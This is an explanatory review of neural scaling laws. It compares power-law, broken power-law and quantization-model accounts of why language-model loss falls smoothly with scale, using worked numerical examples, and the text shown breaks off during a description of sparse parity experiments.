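# Broken neural scaling laws, and whether smooth scaling comes from discrete skills or from the spectrum of the data

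## What do scaling curves show, and what needs explaining?

A neural scaling law is a formula for how a neural network's performance changes with more parameters, data or computation. Researchers usually measure a language model's performance by its loss, a penalty for bad predictions. Over wide ranges of scale, the loss falls along a smooth curve that is often close to a power law. There are two leading explanations for this smoothness. According to the skill account, the curve is an average over many discrete skills, each of which networks learn at its own scale. According to the spectral account, a network learns independent patterns of variation in its data, the strong ones before the weak, and the loss depends on how many it has learned.

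### Loss, scale and the power law

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that followed. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), a probability of one tenth gives 2.3, and a probability of one gives zero. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would produce a loss of 10.8 nats. Scaling curves usually plot the average loss over a large body of text that the model did not train on.

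The horizontal axis can be the number of parameters N (the network's adjustable numbers), the number of training examples D (for language, tokens), the number of training steps S, or the training compute C, measured in arithmetic operations. These quantities are related. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters, so C ≈ 6ND. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10^23 operations. When a model sees each piece of text only once, training for more steps at the same batch size also uses more data.

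Write x for whichever quantity varies while the others are plentiful. The standard form of a scaling law is

L = E + A·x^(−α)

Here L is the loss, E is the irreducible loss that remains at any scale, and L − E is the excess loss. A sets the height of the curve, and the exponent α sets its steepness. Taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log A − α log x, so the excess loss is a straight line with slope −α on a log-log plot. With an exponent of 0.076, using ten times as many parameters leaves 10^(−0.076), or about 84 per cent, of the excess loss. Halving the excess loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

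The floor, E, exists because even a perfect model could not fully predict text. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) interpreted E as the entropy of the data, a measure of its unpredictability. They interpreted the excess as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's, which is the extra loss from predicting with the wrong probabilities. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) makes the same split for each context length. The loss of a model that sees the previous n tokens cannot fall below the entropy of the next token given those n. In practice, E is not known in advance, so researchers estimate it from the same points as A and α. An error in E bends a line that should be straight, or changes its slope.

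### The founding measurements

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large subsets of the same datasets. In all four areas, the error fell as a power of the amount of data. Earlier theory mostly gave exponents of 0.5 or 1, but they measured values between 0.07 and 0.35, which no theory they knew of could explain. Better architectures moved the curve down without making it steeper. In word prediction, two quite different recurrent network designs had almost the same exponent, about 0.066, whereas image classification gave 0.35. If the slope depends on the domain and hardly at all on the network, it probably comes from the data, as both the discrete-skill and spectral accounts propose.

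Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for optimally allocated compute. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, extended the compute trend by two orders of magnitude with only small deviations. Henighan and colleagues found the same power-law form, with a floor on the loss, in images, video and mathematical problems, but could not yet get a meaningful estimate of the floor for language.

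Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, supplied one. From more than 400 training runs they fitted

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The first term is the floor. The second is the loss added by having a finite network, and the third is the loss added by finite training on a finite sample. For the paper's own model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94 nats, so the floor is roughly seven eighths of the predicted loss. These values are less certain than the two decimal places imply. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partially reconstructed the data and disputed the reported confidence intervals.

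Most of the gap between the exponent of 0.34 and Kaplan's 0.076 comes from the floor, E. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a pure power law with E set to zero, so the 84 per cent that remains after a tenfold increase in parameters is a share of the whole loss. The exponent of Hoffmann and colleagues applies only to the part of the loss above 1.69. In their formula, with unlimited data, going from 100 million parameters to a billion lowers the loss from 2.46 to 2.04 nats, which leaves 83 per cent of the total. The two formulas are therefore nearly equally steep over that range, though the match is rough because the two groups used different text and counted parameters differently. An exponent is hard to interpret without knowing the floor used in the fit, and anyone who predicts exponents from a theory has to specify whether they apply to the whole loss or only to the part above the floor.

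The two groups disagreed about how to divide additional compute between model size and data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both in equal proportion, and their model Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, which was four times larger and had used the same compute. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which reduces the size of the model's updates during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule length for all runs, which made short runs look worse than necessary. Scaling curves therefore depend on the training recipe as well as on model size, data and compute.

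The three-term formula is still in use. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adapts it to training on repeated text, and *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits it to the best run at each model and data size.

### The puzzle

Average loss is predictable, but single abilities often look unpredictable. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models do no better than chance and large ones do much better. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, and then the score jumped at 13 billion parameters. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla beat chance at any size in the one-shot setting, but PaLM, a Google model with 540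 billion parameters, did. Extrapolating the earlier scores would have predicted no improvement. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes this as a contrast between "smooth, general" and "abrupt, specific" scaling of capabilities.

The average loss can fall smoothly even if a model learns individual skills abruptly. If a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and learning it lowers the loss on each of those tokens by 3 nats, the average loss falls by only 0.00003 nats. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing the random seed moves the loss by about 0.02, several hundred times as much. A mean loss curve could therefore contain thousands of such jumps without any of them being visible. Kaplan and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, comparing it to economic growth, where the individual inventions behind the growth can't be seen in the smooth total.

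We still need to explain why the total loss follows a power law, and why it has one exponent rather than another. Jumps of arbitrary sizes at arbitrary scales would add up to some falling curve, but we would have no reason to expect a straight line on a log-log plot. It is also unclear whether learning is abrupt at all. On six of their suddenly improving tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling at scales where the score had not yet improved. Some of the abruptness may therefore come from how the tasks are scored, though researchers dispute how much.

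### Two answers

The skill account starts from the fact that, in a long English text, the tenth most common word occurs very roughly a tenth as often as the most common, and the hundredth very roughly a hundredth as often. Frequencies that fall as a power of rank form a Zipf distribution, written here as p_k proportional to k^−(1+α), where p_k is the frequency of the item with rank k. For words, α is near zero. With α = 1, the tenth item would be only a hundredth as frequent as the first. Theories of scaling need α above zero, since otherwise the frequencies of an infinite list would not add up to a finite total.

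Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that skills have frequencies of this kind. They propose that predicting text requires many indivisible pieces of knowledge or ability, which they call quanta, such as retrieving a fact or carrying out an algorithm. A network has either learned a quantum or not. It learns the most used quanta first, and each brings a sudden improvement on the few tokens that depend on it. Larger scale lets the network learn more quanta, and the remaining excess loss comes from the rare ones it hasn't learned. The combined frequency of these unlearned quanta falls as a power of the number learned, so the excess loss does too. On this account, the loss curve is smooth because it averages over many sudden improvements. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) likewise divides the learnable structure of data into discrete patterns with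 Zipf weights.

Two neighbouring pixels in a large collection of grey photographs illustrate the spectral account. Each pixel's brightness is measured from its average, in units that give it a variance of 1. Neighbours tend to be bright or dark together, with a correlation of, say, 0.9, but the sum and difference of their brightnesses vary independently. These independent directions of variation are the eigenmodes of the data. The strength of each is its eigenvalue, here 1.9 for the sum, which captures shared brightness, and 0.1 for the difference. The shared mode therefore accounts for 95 per cent of the total variation. A whole photograph has as many eigenmodes as pixels. Ranked by eigenvalue, broad areas of light and shade are near the top and fine grain is near the bottom. The ranked list of eigenvalues is the spectrum.

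We need a kernel to connect a spectrum with learning. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are to a learner. A simple kernel for photographs multiplies two images pixel by pixel and adds up the products. A learner with this kernel judges a new picture by the known pictures that score as similar to it, and the kernel's eigenmodes are the ones just described. If the learner uses gradient descent (many small corrections, each in the direction that lowers the error fastest) and the error is a squared difference, it learns each mode at a rate proportional to the mode's eigenvalue. In the two-pixel example, it learns the shared brightness 19 times faster than the difference between the pixels.

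On the spectral account, a large network's task divides into contributions from very many modes, whose eigenvalues λ_k fall as a power of rank, with λ_k proportional to k^−(1+α). More data, training steps or parameters allow the network to learn weaker modes, and the excess loss comes from what it has not yet learned. Kaplan and colleagues similarly suggested that the power law in the number of training steps, S, carries information about the spectrum of the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the loss curves around the network's current parameters. The spectral account readily explains smooth scaling because modes can be learned gradually. For example, a network halfway through training may have learned a given mode by a third. Explaining a sudden ability requires some further cause, such as a test that gives no credit for partial progress.

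Both accounts assume that the contents of the data can be ranked along a power law and that the network learns the highest-ranked items first. They differ over whether each item is indivisible. A curve of average loss cannot show which account is right, because it gives only the combined loss remaining across all items at each scale.

### Describing a curve and explaining it

Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without reference to molecules. They hoped for a "statistical mechanics" to go with this "thermodynamics", and admitted that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws. A formula whose constants are fitted to a curve only describes that curve, however good the fit. An explanation would have to derive the exponent from something measured separately, such as the frequencies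 of skills or the spectrum of the data, or predict facts that the average hides, such as how the loss on a single token changes with scale. A good power-law fit is weak evidence for any particular mechanism, because many unrelated processes produce power laws.

A description without an explanation also gives little warning of where it will fail. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that, extended far enough, their law for compute predicts a lower loss than their law for data allows. They put this point at around a trillion parameters, though the estimate is very uncertain. Even within the measured range, the lines are not perfectly straight. Their compute curve has a lump where the best network changes from one layer to two, and they left the one-layer networks out of the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curvature in the best loss for a given compute, enough that small models and large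 models led to different forecasts. Hestness and colleagues found that image classifiers with fewer than about 25 pictures per class did no better than guessing, so their curve starts flat and turns downward later. A single power law can't fit such bends, but the broken neural scaling law (BNSL) can, because it smoothly joins several power-law stretches.

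## What is a broken neural scaling law, and how well does it extrapolate?

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed one formula for scaling curves with any number of bends. For n breaks, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c0) · ∏ (1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i))^(−c_i·f_i)

∏ stands for a product with one bracketed factor for each break, from i = 1 to n. x is the quantity that grows, and y is the score, usually a loss or an error rate. With no breaks, the formula reduces to y = a + b·x^(−c0), the ordinary power law with a floor.

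### The constants

The constant a is the floor, which for a loss is the irreducible loss. The height of the curve depends on b, and c0 is the exponent of the first segment. Each break adds three constants: its position d_i on the x axis, the change c_i in the exponent across it, and its width f_i. A curve with n breaks therefore has 3n + 3 constants, or six for one break and nine for two.

Take a curve with a single break. When x is far below d1, the term (x/d1)^(1/f1) is close to zero, so the bracket is close to 1 and the excess y − a falls as x^(−c0). When x is far above d1, the 1 in the bracket is negligible. The bracket is then close to (x/d1)^(1/f1), and raising that to the power −c1·f1 gives (x/d1)^(−c1), because f1 cancels. The excess now falls as x^(−(c0 + c1)). Between the two stretches, the exponent at any point is

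c0 + c1·u/(1 + u), where u = (x/d1)^(1/f1)

At x = d1, u equals 1 and the exponent is halfway through its change. The middle 80 per cent of the change happens between x = d1/9^f1 and x = d1·9^f1. Over that range, x grows 81-fold when f1 = 1 but only about 1.55-fold when f1 = 0.1, so a smaller f1 means a sharper break.

Caballero and colleagues took the idea of a smoothly broken power law from astrophysicists, who had long used such laws to describe, for example, the energies of cosmic-ray electrons and positrons. Danny Hernandez and colleagues had also written down a version with one break in 2021, in work on how pretraining helps a model that then trains on a new kind of text. Their version combined two simpler laws and had no floor. They mentioned it in passing, only for the number of parameters, and did not fit it to data.

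### Shapes that the older formulas exclude

Caballero and colleagues compared their formula with four older ones, which they label M1 to M4. M1 is a pure power law, and M2 is a power law with a floor. M3 adds a constant inside the power, and their paper gives it in two versions. One version, A·(x + d)^(−α) + c, starts almost flat and then steepens into a power law. The other, A·(1/x + d)^α + c, starts as a power law and then levels off. Both are special cases of the BNSL with one break and f1 = 1. M4 comes from Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin, Behnam Neyshabur and Xiaohua Zhai, who published it in 2022:

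(y − floor)/(chance − y)^k = A·x^(−α)

Here "chance" is the score of random guessing, and k controls how long the curve stays near it.

None of the four can describe a curve that falls, rises and falls again. For M1, M2 and M3, the derivative of y has the same sign at every positive x. M4 gives exactly one x for each value of y, whereas a curve that changed direction would pass through the same y more than once. Yet some networks show double descent, in which the test error falls as the network grows, then rises, then falls again. A BNSL with two breaks can follow this. For instance, c0 = 0.2, c1 = −0.5 and c2 = 0.6 give the three stretches exponents of 0.2, −0.3 and 0.3, and the error rises where the exponent is negative.

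On linear axes, M1, M2 and M3 also lack an inflection point, where a curve that has been falling faster and faster begins to fall more and more slowly. Their second derivatives never change sign, so they fall fastest at the start. On a task where small models can only guess, the error instead stays near chance, drops, and then levels off. M4 can follow that shape, and so can a one-break BNSL with c0 = 0, b equal to the gap between chance and the floor, and f1 below 1. M3 can, however, have an inflection point on a log-log plot, where researchers usually draw scaling curves.

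### How much of a coming break is visible?

A numerical example shows how the width of a break affects forecasting. With a = 0, b = 1, c0 = 0.1, c1 = 0.3 and d1 = 10^6, the exponent rises from 0.1 to 0.4 around x = 1 million. The table compares a smooth break (f1 = 1) and a sharp one (f1 = 0.1) with the curve with no break.

| x | No break | Smooth break | Sharp break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 0.3981 | 0.3969 | 0.3981 |
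| 10^5 | 0.3162 | 0.3073 | 0.3162 |
| 10^6 | 0.2512 | 0.2040 | 0.2460 |
| 10^7 | 0.1995 | 0.0972 | 0.1000 |
| 10^8 | 0.1585 | 0.0397 | 0.0398 |

Extending the first stretch to x = 10^8 gives a forecast four times too high with either break. At x = 10^4, the smooth break has already lowered y by about 0.3 per cent, which is measurable. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that loss varies by 0.02 nats between random seeds, or about 0.7 per cent of a loss of 3 nats, and averaging a few dozen runs at each scale would reduce that variation to well under 0.3 per cent. The sharp break lowers y by only about 3 parts in 10^22 at x = 10^4. No feasible number of runs could detect that, and ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, would round it away. The sharp break lowers y by 1 per cent only once x reaches about 910,000, just short of the break.

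Even a detectable smooth break is hard to pin down from early points. Far below the break, its effect on y depends almost entirely on the ratio c1/d1. Doubling both constants, to c1 = 0.6 and d1 = 2 million, changes y at 10^4 by less than one part in 100,000 but lowers y at 10^8 from 0.040 to 0.015. A forecaster needs either extremely precise measurements or points much nearer the break to tell the two curves apart.

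### The original tests

Caballero and colleagues fitted the formula to the smaller-scale points of each curve and checked its forecasts against larger-scale points they had held back. They searched a grid of possible values for all the constants, then started a least-squares fit from the best ones. They measured forecast error by root mean squared log error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the logarithms of the predicted and true values. An error of 0.05 means forecasts typically miss by about 5 per cent.

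Their main test used a benchmark assembled by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues. Its 72 vision curves show how well networks classify new kinds of image from a few labelled examples, after pretraining on increasingly large parts of the image collection JFT-300M. The BNSL gave the best forecast on 50 of these curves (69.44 per cent), and M4 came next with 10 (13.89 per cent). The benchmark's 20 language curves cover translation, language modelling and tasks from the test collection BIG-Bench. The BNSL was best on 15 of them (75 per cent), while M1 and M3 were each best on 2 (10 per cent).

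The size of the wins also varied a lot. On one ImageNet task, the BNSL had an error of 0.007 against 0.031 for M4. On one task from Caltech101, another image collection, its error was 0.19, more than twice the 0.08 of a plain power law. After looking at the plots, Caballero and colleagues attributed the poor forecasts on Caltech101 and BIG-Bench to fits whose largest point lay near or before a break, with too few points to tell a break from noise. This is plausible, but a forecaster who has not yet seen the larger runs can't easily tell which curves have this problem.

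They also applied the formula to published curves from dozens of other settings, including robotics, speech recognition and game-playing. For double descent they used translation models, and one of the fits had two breaks. In another example, they fit OpenAI's published curve for GPT-4's performance on the company's own code, and the fit predicted the result of a run with more than 100,000 times the compute of the largest fitted point. That distance is impressive, but the test used a single held-out point on a smooth curve.

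Some of these demonstrations used very few data points. The GPT-3 results cover eight model sizes, so Caballero and colleagues fitted seven and held back the largest. A one-break BNSL has six constants, nearly as many as the fitted points. The researchers chose examples in which results varied little between seeds, and they note that many other tasks would need considerably more than seven points. The examples therefore show that the formula can work under good conditions, but not how often it would work on a new task.

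### Four-digit addition

Arithmetic was the best-known case of an ability that seemed to appear without warning, so Caballero and colleagues tested it. They trained a single-block transformer to add four-digit numbers, using between 144 and 1,008 training examples. At each dataset size, they averaged more than 1,000 runs with different seeds. The curve has a break near 415 examples, where it changes from one power law to a steeper one.

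The BNSL accurately forecast the rest of the curve only when the fit included points from training sets of at least 720 examples, well past the break. The largest training set had 1,008 examples, only about 1.4 times as many. This shows that the formula can fit the shape of the curve, including its inflection point, but the sudden improvement was not forecast from data collected before it.

To test whether noise was to blame, Caballero and colleagues generated points from their fitted formula with no random variation, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs. The fit still needed points up to at least 415 examples, right at the break. They concluded that points from well before a sufficiently sharp break aren't enough to forecast what follows it, however many runs are averaged. Points from before a sharp break are also often useless for forecasting beyond it, and dropping them can allow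 a simpler fit. In some of their examples, though, only one fitted point lay beyond the last break, and it could not have determined the new slope without the earlier ones.

Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) found the same limit in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, using a formula that covers several growing quantities at once. They tested it on sparse parity, a task in which a network sees 40 binary inputs and must learn whether an odd or even number of four particular inputs are on, without being told which four. The network's loss does not visibly improve for the first few hundred training steps. The new formula extrapolated the curve well, but in the noiseless version it again needed some fitted points close to each break.

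Getting those points takes more compute for larger models. Each addition run took under two hours on one graphics processor, so a thousand repeats were practical, but nobody can train a frontier language model that many times. Because of the number of runs required, a note in *Ethan Caballero on Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, an interview posted on the forum LessWrong, describes the work as being of "purely theoretical interest" for large language models as of November 2022.

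### An independent comparison

In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) retested all five formulas on the original benchmark and on other collections, including 192 language-model training curves from the ColPret dataset and 16 double-descent curves. They also tested their own method, a transformer trained on 1.6 million synthetic scaling curves, many with breaks at random positions. Given the first part of a real curve, it outputs a range of likely continuations. The table shows each method's average log error, where lower is better.

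| Method | Vision | Language | ColPret | Double descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, power law | 0.105 | 0.059 | 0.073 | 0.114 |
| M2, with a floor | 0.082 | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.114 |
| M3 | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.133 |
| M4 | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.091 |
| BNSL | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.100 | 0.047 |
| Transformer of Lee and colleagues | 0.028 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.034 |

The BNSL's average error on the vision curves is only about 2 per cent lower than M4's. This is compatible with the BNSL winning a large majority of comparisons in the original test, because a few large errors can offset many narrow wins. M4 was more accurate on Caltech101 and CIFAR-100, and the BNSL on the other two image datasets. The BNSL was the worst of the five formulas on ColPret, with more than twice M4's error. It was clearly the best on double descent, as expected, since the other four can't change direction. The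 BNSL's extra constants seem to reduce error when a curve has a complicated shape and increase it when the curve is simple or has few points.

Lee and colleagues proposed a competing method, but one of their results supports the idea behind the BNSL. They trained versions of their transformer on synthetic curves with and without breaks. Including breaks reduced the error from 0.038 to 0.032 on vision and from 0.071 to 0.051 on double descent, and made no difference on language. So breaks seem to be a real feature of many scaling curves, whether or not the BNSL is the best way to forecast them.

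They also found that the BNSL fails when the last fitted stretch is rising, as in the middle of double descent. It predicts that the error will rise forever, but in practice such curves nearly always turn down again. A flat stretch is ambiguous too, since the network may have reached its lowest error or may not yet have begun to improve. A single best-fitting curve does not show this uncertainty. Even so, Lee and colleagues did not train their transformer to predict a new break in a curve that was still falling, because they judged the task inherently too difficult when almost anything could happen next. This agrees with the limit that Caballero and colleagues found.

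### Flexibility and the number of breaks

Critics have objected that a formula with so many constants can fit almost anything. Commenters on *Ethan Caballero on Broken Neural Scaling Laws* called it overparameterised and complained that it can't predict when the next break will come. Caballero replied that this depends on f, because earlier points carry information about the next break only if it is wide enough, and even then extracting that information may take a very large number of runs. This is a fair account of the mathematics, but it concedes most of the objection for sudden breaks, which are the ones people care about most.

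Caballero and colleagues had already accepted in their BNSL paper that with enough segments the formula can fit any smooth curve. They defend it by noting that they judged it on points the fit had not used, where needless flexibility usually makes forecasts worse. In a better controlled comparison in the 2026 paper, they tested four formulas that can all approximate the same curves, given enough breaks, but that build in different assumptions about floors, bottlenecks and overfitting. The version with the most built-in structure gave the best forecast on 14 of 23 vision tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. The version with the least, a direct extension of the BNSL's product of breaks, was best on two vision tasks and no language tasks. All four are equally flexible, so the difference must come from the assumptions. As with the earlier tests, the formulas' inventors ran these themselves.

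Choosing n, the number of breaks, is also difficult. The original method is to hold out the last few points available for fitting, fit the rest with different values of n, and keep the value that best predicts the held-out points. In *All of Ethan Caballero's Comments + Replies*, Caballero referred readers to this method and argued that sigmoids, the S-shaped curves often used for test scores, extrapolate poorly. The method gives a definite answer, but it requires holding out the largest runs, which are usually the fewest and most informative. It also can't select a break beyond all the available points.

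The fitted constants can be unstable, because quite different values may fit the same points almost equally well, as the example with c1/d1 showed. When Lee and colleagues replaced the single best fit with a method that samples many plausible sets of constants, the BNSL's average vision error rose from 0.041 to 0.065 and varied considerably between three repetitions. M4's error stayed at 0.042 with almost no variation. Some of the longer sampling runs for the BNSL failed to converge.

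Researchers still use the formula, usually with one break. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses it as a baseline for predicting a language model's accuracy on a task from its average loss, and notes that the formula gives no estimate of uncertainty. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of models that predict the results of a robot's actions, includes it among four candidate laws. The one-break version in that study takes total compute as its only input, so its predictions don't depend on how compute is split between model size and data.

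*Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) studies networks that predict optical properties of materials. Networks with about a million parameters followed a simple power law in the amount of data, which the paper interprets as a sign that model size and data were well matched. Over the full range of sizes, a smoothly broken law described the effect of data better, and the sharpness of the break depended on the architecture. A break can therefore reflect a mismatch between the network and its dataset, not just a property of the task.

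### What a good fit says about mechanism

In 2022, Caballero and colleagues placed "relatively high probability" on some smoothly broken power law being the true form of many, and perhaps all, neural scaling curves. If the number of breaks is unlimited, it's hard to see what evidence could count against this claim. In logarithms, the formula is a straight line plus one smooth bend per break. Caballero and colleagues proved in 2026 that enough such bends can approximate any positive continuous curve over a finite range to any desired accuracy, so some BNSL would fit the losses whatever process produced them. The informative finding is that one or two breaks are often enough, which means an explanation of scaling has to produce long, nearly straight stretches with few changes of slope.

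Very different processes can also lead to exactly the same formula. The 2026 paper shows that the sum of two power laws is a BNSL with one break. If one part of the loss falls as x^(−p) and another as x^(−q), with p larger than q, the first dominates at small x and the second at large x. The total has c0 = p, c1 = q − p and f1 = 1/(p − q). If parameters and data grow in a fixed ratio, the excess loss in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues is such a sum, with exponents of 0.34 and 0.28. Here f1 is about 17, so the middle 80 per cent of the change in slope would take more than 30 orders of magnitude, which is too gradual to notice on a plot.

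A sum of power laws with positive weights can only become less steep on a log-log plot, because the slowest-falling term eventually dominates. The four-digit addition curve becomes steeper at its break, so such a sum can't explain it. The skill account can, at least in principle, if many skills become learnable at nearly the same scale, and so can the spectral account if the ranked eigenvalues fall more steeply beyond a certain rank. Fitting d1 and c1 to the loss curve can't distinguish between these explanations.

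## How can learning discrete skills produce a smooth curve?

If a network learns skills one at a time, its loss falls in steps. The steps can add up to a straight line on a log-log plot, but only if the skills' frequencies follow a particular pattern, with some skills much more common than others.

### A learner that only memorises

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studied perhaps the simplest learner that can produce such a line. Each example has a single feature, such as a word, which completely determines its label. The learner stores each feature it sees in a table, along with its label. It is therefore always right when a feature comes up again, and makes an error only when a feature is new.

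Let p_k be the frequency of feature k. The chance that n examples all miss this feature is (1 − p_k)^n, so the expected error on the next example is

error(n) = Σ p_k·(1 − p_k)^n

The sum runs over all features. The same formula gives the chance that the next animal a biologist finds belongs to a species new to the survey.

The shape of the curve depends entirely on how frequent each feature is. If there are 1,000 equally common features, the error after n examples is about e^(−n/1000), which is 37 per cent after 1,000 examples and 0.005 per cent after 10,000. On a log-log plot, this curve starts almost flat and then falls steeply.

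With Zipf frequencies, p_k proportional to k^−(1+α), the curve is a sum of many such exponentials that decay at different rates. After n examples, the learner has almost certainly seen the features that are much more common than 1 in n, and has missed most of those that are much rarer. The boundary is at the rank k where p_k is about 1/n, so this rank grows as n^(1/(1+α)). The features beyond rank k have a combined frequency proportional to k^−α. The error therefore falls as n^(−α/(1+α)), which is a power law.

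The exponent is 0.5 when α = 1 and about 0.09 when α = 0.1. In the second case, ten times the data leaves 81 per cent of the error. Hutter found exponents close to these in simulations. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) also derives an exponential curve from equal frequencies and a power law from Zipf frequencies.

Hutter wanted to explain why measured exponents are often smaller than the 0.5 or 1 of earlier theory. Those values are typical of a model with a fixed, finite number of parameters, which eventually only estimates the same parameters more precisely. He conjectured that smaller exponents require data of unbounded complexity, so that there is always something new to learn. They also require feature frequencies that fall slowly with rank, as in a Zipf distribution. If the frequencies fall exponentially, then even with infinitely many features the error falls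 as 1/n, which is still a power law but much steeper than most measured curves.

Any real list of features is finite. Hutter calculated the learning curve for the words in a book from the Calgary Corpus, a standard collection of test files. More than half of the distinct words occur only once. The curve is close to a power law over a moderate range and then falls faster, because the learner begins to run out of new words.

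The learner can't generalise, so it can't use the labels of "cat" and "dog" to predict the label of "fox". Hutter called the model "totally unrealistic" for deep learning, though he thought it captured a true reason for scaling laws in data. He did not know whether the relation between the two exponents would hold outside the model, and he did not consider the number of parameters.

### From quanta to exponents

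Michaud and colleagues replaced features with quanta and extended the argument to parameters and training steps. Their theory rests on three hypotheses: quanta are discrete, well-trained networks learn the most useful ones first, and how often each is used in prediction follows a power law.

To derive the scaling law, suppose that each token depends on exactly one quantum, and that quantum k is the relevant one with probability

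p_k = k^−(1+α)/ζ(1+α)

Here ζ(1+α) is the sum of k^−(1+α) over all k, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose also that the loss on a token is b before the network learns the relevant quantum and a afterwards. Once the network has learned the first n quanta, its average loss is

L_n = a·(p_1 + … + p_n) + b·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) = a + (b − a)·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The floor is a, and the excess loss is b − a multiplied by the combined frequency of the unlearned quanta. Replacing the remaining sum with an integral gives

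L_n − a ≈ (b − a)·n^−α/(α·ζ(1+α))

With α = 0.4, the most common quantum matters for 32 per cent of tokens. Learning the first 100 quanta leaves about 13 per cent of the original excess loss, and learning the first 1,000 leaves about 5 per cent. Learning the 101st quantum removes only 0.4 per cent of the excess loss left after the first 100.

In general, learning one more quantum after the first n lowers the excess loss by a fraction of about α/n and increases n by a fraction 1/n. On a log-log plot, the curve is a staircase with steps about α/n high and 1/n wide. Its overall slope stays at −α, and the steps soon become too small to see.

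Nobody can count a language model's quanta directly, so the theory has to relate n to quantities that researchers control. Michaud and colleagues made a separate assumption for each:

**Parameters.** Every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, so the number learned is proportional to N. The excess loss falls as N^−α.

**Data.** The network learns a quantum once the training set contains at least τ examples that use it. In a set of D examples, about D·p_k use quantum k, so the last quantum learned is the n-th, where D·p_n = τ. This makes n proportional to D^(1/(1+α)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). This is Hutter's formula with a threshold of τ examples instead of one.

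**Training steps.** The number of steps needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k, because a rarer quantum contributes less to the average gradient, which the network learns from. By the same algebra as for data, the excess loss after S training steps falls as S^(−α/(1+α)). This applies when the network trains on fresh data throughout, whereas the threshold applies when it trains repeatedly on a fixed set.

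With α = 0.4, a model with ten times the parameters can learn ten times as many quanta, which leaves 10^−0.4, or about 40 per cent, of the excess loss. Ten times the data lets it learn only about 5.2 times as many, which leaves about 52 per cent, because each new quantum is rarer than the last and takes more data to learn. Halving the excess loss takes 5.7 times the parameters or 11.3 times the data.

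The threshold also makes the curve less noisy than in Hutter's model, where one example is enough to learn a feature and the rare features a learner sees depend on chance. If a quantum needs hundreds of examples, the number of those examples in a random training set varies by only a few per cent, so different training sets of the same size yield nearly the same quanta.

This derivation turns one power law into another. It starts from the power law for frequencies, which the third hypothesis assumes and the theory does not explain. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* proposes an origin in percolation theory, which studies how randomly linked points join into clusters. In that model, a dataset can consist of discrete clusters whose sizes follow a power law, and the clusters act as quanta. Alternatively, a single low-dimensional surface can dominate the data, and scaling then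 comes from approximating a function on that surface increasingly finely. If natural data resembles the percolation model, the third hypothesis would follow from the structure of the data.

### Five hundred parity problems

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on multitask sparse parity, which combines many problems of the kind that Caballero and colleagues used to test their 2026 formula. Each input has 500 control bits and 100 task bits. Only one control bit is on, and it indicates which of 500 subtasks the network has to solve. Each subtask has its own three task bits, chosen at random, and the answer is whether their sum is even or odd. For example, if subtask 2 uses bits 7, 31 and 90, and these are 1, 0 and 1, the answer is "even".

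Parity suits the purpose because someone who knows only two of the three relevant bits can do no better than guess. The control bits follow a Zipf distribution with α = 0.4, so the most common subtask makes up about 34 per cent of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000.

The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. In one set of runs, they trained on fresh batches of 20,000 examples for 200,000 steps. In another, they trained repeatedly on fixed sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples, and the researchers recorded the lowest loss during training. On average, the rarest subtask appears less than once in the smallest of these sets and nearly 300 times in the largest.

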